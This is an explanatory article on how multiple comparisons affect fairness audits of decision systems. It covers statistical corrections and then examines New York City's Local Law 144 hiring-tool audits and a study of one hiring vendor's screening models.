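# Why auditing many subgroups almost guarantees some finding of disparity

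## How the number of comparisons changes what an audit finds

A fairness audit checks whether a decision system gives different results to different groups of people. The system might be software that ranks job applicants, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, or a language model that reads résumés. The auditor sorts the people in a record of the system's outputs by sex, race, age or another attribute, then compares some rate across the resulting subgroups, such as women or applicants over 50.

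Because audits work from limited data, two groups that a system treats identically will still show slightly different rates, just as two runs of a hundred coin tosses rarely give the same number of heads. In a single comparison, the auditor can set the risk of mistaking chance for unfairness in advance and keep it small. But many audits involve dozens of comparisons and some involve thousands, so finding a disparity somewhere is close to certain even when the system treats everybody alike. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, write of the "inevitability of finding some disparity when auditing over many groups". Real discrimination also produces disparities, though, often in the small groups where chance differences tend to be largest.

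### The numbers an audit compares

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. If a hiring tool passes 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women on to an interview, the selection rates are 50% and 38%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so the women's ratio is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent. The rule is in federal guidelines from 1978, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has moved to rescind, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The rule has always made allowance for chance, and under the text in the EEOC (2024) regulations, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as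 adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

To judge significance, the auditor first assumes that the tool treats men and women alike. The p-value is the probability that luck alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. For 50 against 38 out of 100 it is about 0.09, so a tool that treats both groups alike would show a gap at least this large roughly one time in eleven. Before looking at the data, the auditor fixes a significance level, α, usually 0.05, and reports a disparity only if the p-value falls below it. The gap in this example is not significant, although its impact ratio fails the four-fifths rule. With the same rates but 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the p-value drops below one in a million. With 10,000 people in each group, rates of 50% and 48% give a p-value of about 0.005, which is significant, and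 an impact ratio of 0.96, which easily passes the four-fifths rule.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compared two audit methods in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. They randomly split two standard datasets 20 times, one of US criminal defendants and one of census incomes, then trained and audited a model on each split. One method used a fixed cut-off, a gap of ten percentage points, and the other used a significance test that adjusts to the size of the group. For one small group of defendants, the cut-off signalled unfairness in about half the splits, depending on who happened to be in the sample, while the test found nothing significant in any of them. In the census data, the cut-off missed a gap in a large group that the test caught.

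An audit can also miss a disparity that exists. Power is the probability that a test detects a real disparity of a given size. If the true rates are 50% and 38%, an auditor with 100 people in each group has power of only about 0.4, and needs about 270 in each to reach 0.8, a common target. In a small enough group, no result can be significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how this limit depends on the overall refusal rate. If a system refuses half of everybody, a group of ten needs nine refusals before the disparity is significant. If it refuses 90% of everybody, a group of fewer than 35 cannot reach significance even when the system refuses every member. A finding of "no significant disparity" in a small group may only mean that the group was too small for the test to detect one.

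### Why auditors cross the attributes

An auditor could keep the noise down by comparing men with women, one racial group with another, and stopping there. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, gave a simple example of what that would miss. Imagine a population that divides evenly by sex and evenly by race, with no link between the two, and a classifier that approves Black men and white women and nobody else. The approval rates are then:

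| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| **White** | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| **Both groups** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Men and women have equal rates, as do the two racial groups, so every impact ratio in the margins of the table is 1.0. Inside the table, however, the impact ratio for Black women is zero. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to suit one party, and stress that it can happen unintentionally.

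Black women are an intersectional group, one that combines two or more attributes. The idea goes back to Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued that discrimination against Black women differs from what women in general or Black people in general experience. Researchers usually cite the example of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) describes accuracy gaps in such software that were larger for Black women than for either broad group. Kearns and colleagues found milder versions of this pattern when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common techniques for making models fair often satisfied single-attribute tests but left substantial gaps for intersectional groups.

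Exam designers routinely check whether a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. *Beg to DIFfer* (An and Kim, 2025) reviews studies in which researchers flagged more questions as suspect when they crossed race, sex and income than when they checked each attribute alone. Single-attribute checks may have missed real bias, or the count may have risen because the researchers ran more tests, which the first of these studies did not correct for. Later studies tried to correct for this and still found more suspect questions, which suggests that real bias is at least part of the explanation.

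### How quickly the groups multiply

With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2^n full intersections, which means 4 for two attributes, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. An auditor who also keeps the broader groups has 3^n − 1, because each attribute can be yes, no or left open, and leaving them all open gives the whole population. That makes 8 groups for the table above and 242 for five attributes. Most real attributes have more than two values. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts the groups a European audit might face. Three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 intersectional groups, even without age. If 10,000 people were spread evenly over those groups, each group would have fewer than four.

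The number of comparisons also grows with everything else the auditor varies. If a hiring tool serves ten job roles and the auditor checks the selection rate, error rate and average score in each role for 32 groups, the audit makes 960 comparisons.

If there is no limit on how to define a group, the search cannot fail. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group consisting of the people it got wrong. Nobody could name that group before seeing the results, and they compare the exercise to overfitting, the error of fitting a model to the accidents of one dataset. Their remedy is to audit only groups that reasonably simple rules over the protected attributes can describe. (The formal condition is a bounded VC dimension, which measures how flexibly a family of rules can carve up data.)

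With that limit in place, they argue, the number of groups is not a major statistical obstacle, because the amount of data required grows with the number of attributes and not with the far larger number of groups. Their argument depends on multiplying each group's disparity by the group's share of the population, so small groups whose rates nobody can estimate well count for very little. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this gives the smallest groups the weakest protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, the audit would certify a model as fair even if it were wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population. That objection seems decisive for an audit meant to protect people, but an auditor who accepts it has to give small groups full weight even though their estimated rates are noisy.

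### The chance of at least one false finding

A false finding is a disparity that an audit reports although none exists beyond chance. Suppose the system treats every group alike, and the auditor makes K comparisons at significance level α. Suppose also that the comparisons are independent, meaning that luck in one has no bearing on luck in another. Each comparison comes out clean with probability 1 − α, so all K come out clean with probability (1 − α)^K. The chance of at least one false finding is whatever remains:

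1 − (1 − α)^K

At α = 0.05, the probability of at least one false finding is 51% for 14 comparisons, 69% for 23 and 99.4% for 100. Statisticians call the set of tests a family of comparisons and this probability the family-wise error rate.

Using the four-fifths rule instead of p-values does not avoid this problem. If a tool selects every applicant with the same 50% probability, and an audit compares 14 groups of 100 applicants each, the highest selection rate will typically be 58% or 59% by chance and the lowest 41% or 42%. That gives an impact ratio of about 0.71, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The rule compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and chance tends to push that rate higher as the number of groups grows.

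Real subgroups overlap. Black women are counted among both women and Black people, so the comparisons share data and the formula no longer holds exactly. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a set of online statistics notes, puts the chance of a false finding between α and K times α when no real disparities exist. If a hundred comparisons were all identical, the chance would stay at 5%. Heavy overlap lowers the chance from the independent case towards that minimum.

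Overlap between subgroups does not, however, change the average number of false findings. In a fair system, a hundred comparisons at α = 0.05 produce five on average, regardless of how the groups are related. But overlap makes the false findings cluster. More audits have none, and the rest may contain six or ten at once, many in the same direction, which looks much like a pattern of discrimination. Comparing every group with the same reference group has a similar effect. If the most-selected group's rate is high by chance in the sample, every other group looks worse off beside it.

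An and Kim describe another effect of overlap, signal interference, which occurs only when there is a real disparity. Suppose an exam question is unfairly hard for low-income students, and income and race are closely correlated in the sample. Tests for racial bias may then flag the question too, because they compare largely the same sets of people. The audit would link a real disparity to the wrong attribute, or to two attributes when only one is responsible, and more data would not fix this.

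### Two corrections

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 comparisons and α = 0.05, the auditor reports a disparity only if its p-value is below 0.0005. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays at or below 100 × 0.0005 = 5%, even if the groups overlap.

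Strong positive overlap between tests makes the Bonferroni correction much stricter than it needs to be. People often blame its failure to account for independence, but *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* shows that this hardly matters: for 100 independent tests, the exact threshold would be 0.000513 instead of 0.0005. An and Kim worry about strong overlap and propose finding the threshold by simulation. The analyst fits a model to the data and uses it to generate many artificial datasets with the same people and overlaps but no bias, then sees how extreme the results get by chance alone.

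Bonferroni also guards against any false finding at all, which may be more protection than an auditor wants. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that in many problems a few errors are tolerable as long as they remain a small part of what the analyst reports. Comparing two treatments across many subgroups was one of their own examples. They proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, and gave a procedure for doing it:

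1. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th smallest a threshold of (i/K) × q, where q is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Report that comparison and every comparison with a smaller p-value, even one that missed its own threshold.

Benjamini and Hochberg tried their procedure on a trial of a heart-attack treatment with 15 comparisons, nine of which had p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, and three comparisons pass it, one on allergic reactions and two on bleeding. The fourth smallest p-value, 0.0095, was for the drop in deaths. It fails Bonferroni but passes Benjamini–Hochberg, where its threshold is (4/15) × 0.05 = 0.0133. The fifth, 0.0201, misses its threshold of 0.0167, and all the larger ones miss theirs, so the procedure yields four findings instead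 of three. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the same steps to the subgroups of an AI audit, under the name "false flagging rate".

When a system has no real disparities, every finding of disparity is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% therefore protects such a system as well as Bonferroni at 5%, at least under the conditions of its proof. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proves a version for audits, but only for groups that share no members. An audit that tests women, Black people and Black women meets neither condition because these groups overlap.

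### A hundred comparisons, ten real disparities

Suppose an audit makes 100 independent comparisons. Ten of them involve a real disparity, each large enough that an ordinary test at α = 0.05 would detect it with power 0.8. In the other 90 there is nothing to find. On average, four ways of running the audit give these results:

| Approach | Real disparities found, of 10 | False findings | False share of all findings |
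|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Bonferroni | 2.5 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 4 | 0.2 | 5% |
| No correction, then a retest of flagged groups on fresh data | 6.4 | 0.2 | 3% |

Without a correction, the auditor detects most of the real disparities, but the 90 subgroups with no real disparity also produce an average of 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false findings, and the report gives readers no way to distinguish them. The Bonferroni correction removes the false findings but also most of the real ones. At its threshold of 0.0005, a disparity that would have been detected 80% of the time is detected only 25% of the time. Benjamini–Hochberg detects more of the real disparities than Bonferroni but still misses six out of ten.

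The Bonferroni threshold gets stricter with each comparison the auditor makes, which invites abuse. A vendor who wants a clean report can add comparisons that nobody was worried about, making it harder for the comparison that matters to reach significance. An auditor who wants a scandal can run a hundred tests, publish only the three that found a disparity, and apply no correction because the report contains only three. Ferrara and colleagues warn of the related risk that auditors will pick whichever fairness measure suits their goals, and they ask for a report of every measure tested. Readers need a full list of the comparisons to recalculate the correction themselves.

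Retesting gives the best results in the table. The auditor flags about 12 or 13 groups in the first round, collects a new sample of the same size for those groups only, and keeps the disparities that appear again. A real disparity is found in both rounds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while a false one appears twice with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the 90 groups with no real disparity produce about 0.2 false findings on average. The sample has to be new because testing the old one again would reproduce the same false findings.

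Much of the benefit of retesting comes from having more data. An auditor who doubled the sample for all 100 comparisons at the start and then applied Bonferroni would find about 6.8 of the ten. An auditor who retests finds almost as many while collecting only about an eighth as much new data, provided the auditor can sample by group. However, about one in five audits that use retesting still ends with at least one false finding, compared with one in 23 under Bonferroni.

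Which error matters more depends on how the audit's result will be used. Cherian and Candès distinguish flagging a group that a model may be harming from certifying that the model performs adequately. When flagging, they control only the false discovery rate, which allows some false flags, because they consider a false certificate more serious. Tang and colleagues distinguish formally declaring that a system has broken a limit from warning early that it might have. For both tasks, they first set a tolerance and then test whether the disparity exceeds it, rather than whether it differs from zero, so a detectable gap of half a percentage point need not count as a violation.

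They then simulated audits of 26 separate groups with about 38 people in each. In one set-up, half the groups exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation. A strict method for formal declarations found 19% of those groups, and on average 4% of its flags were false. A more sensitive screening method found 58%, with 16% of flags false. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the screening method falsely flagged at least one group in 90% of the simulated audits, against 5% for the strict method. A regulator could reasonably use the screening method's results to decide where to look next, but they would hardly justify a fine.

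### Where a reported disparity comes from

Some reported disparities are due to chance, and corrections and retests remove these. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes "fairness overfitting", in which developers train a model to close gaps that were only noise and lose accuracy without making the model fairer. The paper proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. The score is 3 points if the data are compatible with any gap from 3 to 21 points, and zero if they are compatible with no gap.

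Some disparities come from a conflict between measures. Groups often differ in their base rate, the share of members who have the outcome a model predicts, such as rearrest. When base rates differ, no imperfect yes-or-no prediction can give every group the same results on all three of these measures: the share of warnings that are correct, the share of cases missed, and the false positive rate (the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags). Given enough data, an auditor who checks all three will find a gap in at least one, and will find it again when the audit is repeated.

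Some disparities are real differences in how the system treats people. These persist in fresh data, though a real difference may be small enough to tolerate, or may belong to an overlapping group rather than the one in the report. Disparities caused by a conflict between measures also persist, so adjusting the significance level can't distinguish them from real harms. To tell them apart, the auditor has to work out which measure matches the harm that people could suffer, and then look at how the system reached its decisions about them.

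## New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use software to score or screen applicants only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Every auditor must make the same comparisons, so the summaries show how often audits of a fixed list of subgroups find a disparity.

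### What an audit must contain

Under *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for 23 categories: two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The most-selected group in each of these three breakdowns has a ratio of 1.0 by definition, but the other 20 ratios can be lower.

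For tools that give applicants a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. With either kind of tool, the auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and rate.

The law sets no pass mark for these audits. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers need not take any specific action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. People who read the audits usually use the four-fifths rule. The city also sets no test for whether a disparity could be due to chance. An auditor may use substitute "test data" if an employer has too little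 data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but DCWP has set no standard for what that means. Statistical significance applies to a single comparison, while these audits make 20 comparisons.

A worked example in the rules shows this problem. The tool selects about 48% of about 2,570 applicants, and only one of the 23 ratios fails the four-fifths rule by falling below 0.8. That ratio is 0.79, for Native American women, and it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected 8 of the 17 instead of 7. The gap between these women and White men, the most-selected group, has a p-value of about 0.4, so chance could easily explain it. Black applicants pass the rule with a ratio of 0.84, but there are 390 of them, and their gap with White applicants has a p-value of about 0.009. That is the strongest evidence of a disparity in the table, though it narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083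 for six racial comparisons.

### What the published audits report

The city keeps no central register of audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women.

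Chance alone would produce that pattern. The comparison by sex has only one ratio that can fall short, and its two groups are usually large, while the intersectional comparison has 13 such ratios and the smallest groups. Racial discrimination would also produce the pattern, and the results give some support to both explanations. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. In the other 59%, Gerchick and colleagues saw no clear trend in which groups had higher or lower rates.

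The headline figure of 53% also depends on what counts as one result. If the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both count as separate sets of results, the share with at least one low ratio drops to 23%, because each set has fewer comparisons. Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue also posted what seem to be the same results, which Gerchick and colleagues call "silent duplicates".

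In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it compares each group with the most-selected one. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes made a different group the comparator. One other audit used the most-selected group among those that made up more than 2% of the data, so a smaller group with a higher rate had a ratio above 1. That breaks the definition, but it is a sensible precaution because it prevents the results of a handful of people from determining every other group's ratio.

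About one in six reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. If those scores were unrelated to race or sex, any disparity the audit found was due to chance.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, had more reassuring results. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. The team found 18 employers that had posted an audit report, and 13 of the reports were unique. Those 13 contained 386 impact ratios. Wright and colleagues report that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, although their count of nine low ratios works out to nearly 98%.

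A vendor can truthfully report that 96% of ratios pass while a critic truthfully reports that more than half of audits of the same tools contain a failure. If an audit has 20 ratios that could fall below 0.8, and each has a 4% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one low ratio is 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%. (With nine low ratios in 386, it would be 38%.) The 56% is close to the 53% that Gerchick and colleagues found, but the comparison is only illustrative because the two teams studied different samples. The calculation also treats ratios as independent, whereas those within an audit share applicants and a comparator, so low ones tend to cluster in the same audits. Some of the low ratios may reflect real discrimination, so the 4% is not a rate of false findings.

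### The problem with the most-selected group

The city compares each group with the group that has the highest rate, which makes low ratios more common. In the earlier example of a fair tool, with 14 groups of 100 people, luck raises the top group's rate, so an average group has a ratio of about 0.85 and three or four of the 14 fall below 0.8. Wright and colleagues mention a variant of the impact ratio that compares each group with the whole pool of candidates. With that variant, the same tool would produce only about one ratio below 0.8 for every four audits.

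But comparing each group with the whole pool can hide favouritism. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a favoured group that makes up a fifth of applicants, and 45% of everyone else. Everyone else has a ratio of 0.75 against the favoured group, but 0.94 against the whole pool, whose rate is 48%. An auditor could instead choose a comparator, such as the largest group, before seeing the results. This removes the bias from picking a group whose rate is highest by chance, but the largest group may not be the one the tool favours.

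How low the ratios go by chance depends on the selection rate, p, and the number of people in each group, n. The typical error in a group's observed rate, as a fraction of the true rate, is

c = √((1 − p) / (np))

With 14 groups, the highest rate is on average about 1.7 of these units above the true rate and the lowest about 1.7 below it. The lowest impact ratio is therefore roughly (1 − 1.7c) / (1 + 1.7c). For a tool that treats all 14 groups identically, that gives:

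| True selection rate | People per group | Typical highest rate | Typical lowest rate | Typical lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 58.5% | 41.5% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 52.7% | 47.3% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 100 | 15% | 5% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 11.6% | 8.4% | 0.72 |

An audit of a tool that passes one applicant in ten needs nine times as many applicants as an audit of a tool that passes half, if chance is to affect their impact ratios equally. Even with 14,000 applicants spread evenly over the groups, a fair tool that passes one in ten would usually fail the four-fifths rule for at least one group.

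Scoring tools are less affected by this problem because about half of all applicants score above the median. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs and that the median is an unrealistic one. Disparities can grow towards the top of the scale, so the choice of cut-off matters. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in two equally large groups, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 46% of that group and 54% of the other score above the median, for a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the ratio is 0.70. The city's measure is less noisy than a measure at the real cut-off would be, but it can miss the disparity applicants face.

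### Correcting a summary of many groups

Auditors often want one number for how much a tool's results vary across groups. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six such measures. One is the highest rate divided by the lowest, which is the reciprocal of the city's lowest impact ratio. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true differences on average, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. Someone who compared a model's results across 15 age bands and then across 40 languages could conclude that it was less fair by language, even if the true differences were equally large.

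For one of the measures, the variance of the groups' rates, Lum and colleagues derive the size of the error exactly:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Sampling variance is the part of the observed variance that is due to chance. For a group of n people with a rate of p, it is p(1 − p)/n, which an auditor can estimate from the data. To correct for chance, the auditor subtracts the average sampling variance from the observed variance and treats a negative result as zero. If 14 groups of 100 people all have a true rate of 50%, their observed rates typically have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, which the correction attributes to chance.

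A confidence interval for the corrected figure needs a further correction. A common method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the auditor's own data and records how much the estimate varies. This resampling adds random variation to what is already in the data. In simulations with 100 groups that a model treated equally well, 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance, even after the simple correction. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result. Their "double-corrected" intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of runs, depending on the scenario.

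They then tried the method on a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model was better at identifying high earners in some racial and age groups than in others. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so chance could explain the differences.

Applying the simple correction to the 14 intersectional groups in the city's worked example also gives an estimate of zero, because chance alone would produce more spread than the table contains. But about two-thirds of that expected spread comes from three groups with 73 people in total. The noise in their rates hides any differences among the large groups, including the gap between Black and White applicants. The method can help determine whether a long table of rates varies more than chance would explain, but it can't show which group a tool harms. Lum and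 colleagues warn that a system with a small measured disparity may still be unfair.

### The 2% exclusion

According to Wright and colleagues, the city let auditors exclude small categories because of concern that low statistical power would distort the results. In the worked example, an auditor could drop the ratios for all Native American applicants, Native American men, Native American women, and Pacific Islander women. Every remaining ratio would be above 0.8. The exclusion would have removed an unreliable finding, since the one low ratio was based on 17 people.

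A percentage is a poor guide to noise, though, because noise depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total. A second example in the city's rules has only 168 applicants. Groups of four people make up 2.4% of that total, so they are included, and 14 of the 23 ratios are below 0.8. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, even though a sample that large is enough to estimate the group's selection rate to within about two percentage points.

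The exclusion also affects the same groups each time. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) compares the 2% threshold with census figures for New York City. American Indian and Alaska Native men and women each make up 0.11% of the population, and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander men and women each make up 0.02%. If a tool's applicants mirrored the city, 8 of the 23 ratios would be optional, namely six for these two groups and two for men and women of two or more races. Collecting more data would not change this, because each group's share would stay the same. Wright and colleagues found that employers had used the threshold to leave out 20% of impact ratios in the published reports, mostly for Indigenous groups.

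Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm Eticas sells software for complying with the law, recommend abolishing the exclusion. On its own, that would make the noisy ratios prominent again. A better rule would require auditors to report every ratio with an interval showing how much it could vary by chance. The ratio of 0.79 for Native American women would then carry a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.4, showing that 17 applicants are too few to establish whether there is a disparity. For groups this small, auditors would have to combine several years of data to detect anything but an extreme disparity.

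### Missing demographic data

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and DCWP does not allow auditors to infer it. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was available for. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the highest and lowest selection rates each group could have had. If a tool selected s of a group's a known applicants, and x people are of unknown background, the group's true rate lies between

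s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to this group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that the tool selected them all.

The worked example in the city's rules has 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. Of the applicants known to be Black, 170 out of 390 were selected, but the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 66%, depending on how many of the 250 are Black and how many of those were selected. If the rate for White applicants is held fixed, the impact ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. For Native American applicants, with 18 selected out of 41, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78.

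Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind this figure is unlikely to hold, and it cannot hold for every group at once. If they assume instead that the unknown applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure falls to 28%. They doubt this milder assumption too, after reviewing research on how employers collect demographic data. In the city's example, the milder assumption still allows a ratio as low as 0.77 for Black applicants.

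Auditors could narrow these limits by using a count they already have, the number of applicants with unknown backgrounds whom the tool selected. If it selected 120 of the 250, at most 130 of them can be rejected Black applicants, and the lower limit for Black applicants' ratio rises from 0.51 to 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits include this count. Their limits do not account for chance, which would widen them further. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from missing data unless a larger share of applicants disclose their background.

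### Unpublished audits and enforcement

Researchers can study only the audits that employers chose to publish. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. When an employer has posted no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law or never had to comply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The 96% figure therefore probably makes hiring tools look better than they are.

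Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case. With 20 ratios in each audit, even an employer with a fair tool runs a substantial risk of publishing one below 0.8 by chance, so lawyers have reason to advise against publication whether or not the tool discriminates.

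The city has done little to counter that advice. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarizes the review on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, the audit firm behind most of the ratios above 1. DCWP had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found minimal non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving issues such as the quality of the audits, the data and the auditors' independence. When the staff phoned in test complaints, most of the calls never reached DCWP.

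DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review audits more closely, with technical help from another city agency, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. None of the recommendations that Timko and Schmidt describe deals with chance, the choice of comparator or the number of comparisons.

Enforcement may become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and it has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. If DCWP's analysts treat every ratio below 0.8 as a lead, they will find at least one lead in about half of all audits, and they will need to check each group's size before deciding which leads to pursue.

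## One hiring vendor, 1,746 job positions

The New York summaries contain only totals, and employers chose which ones to publish. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) instead uses individual applications, nearly 4.2 million of them, from 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened every application with its models, so researchers can run the same test on hundreds of positions.

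Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, on average 58% of the applicants for a position. Bommasani and colleagues count everyone else as rejected, because the average position draws 2,404 applications and recruiters are unlikely to look at applicants pymetrics doesn't recommend.

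### The two-part test

In the study, a position has adverse impact against a racial group only if the gap is both large and statistically significant. It is large if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8. It is significant if z, the gap divided by its typical chance error, is at least 1.96:

z = (s_top − s) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n_top + 1/n) )

Here s is the share of the group's applicants that the model recommends, s_top is that share for the most-recommended group, n and n_top are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the share recommended in the two groups combined. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

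Suppose a model recommends 58% of 500 White applicants and 44% of 200 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.76 and z is about 3.4, so the position fails both parts of the test. When the top group's rate is 58% and each group has about 140 people, the two parts flag gaps of about the same size. With smaller groups, a gap must be larger to be significant than to fail the ratio part, and with larger groups the reverse is true.

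Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. That minimum seems to apply to all racial groups together, so a single group could be much smaller. The z formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a model recommends 17 of 27 White applicants and none of three Black applicants, z is 2.1 and the position fails. But a model that picked 17 of those 30 applicants at random would pass over all three Black applicants about 7% of the time.

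### Pooled data and single positions

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, pymetrics had recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.525/0.583 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule because it is above 0.80. The gap between Black and White applicants is still certainly not due to chance, since with about 155,000 applications from Black applicants and 640,000 from White applicants, it has a z of about 41.

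Testing each position separately changed the result. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 82 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 47 against Asian applicants.

Pooling results across jobs can hide disparities that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for each job. If the tool recommends 70% of Black and 50% of White applicants for the warehouse job, and 40% of Black and 60% of White applicants for the finance job, the pooled rate is 55% for both groups. The pooled impact ratio is then 1.0, although the ratio is 0.67 for Black applicants to the finance job and 0.71 for White applicants to the warehouse job.

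Bana told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that this was "roughly the pattern we found". Readers can't tell from the published figures how much of the effect is cancellation, because an impact ratio never rises above 1, however strongly a position favours a group. Black applicants still had a lower rate in the pooled data, so some of the effect must be dilution, where averaging severe gaps at some positions with mild gaps at many others hides the severe ones.

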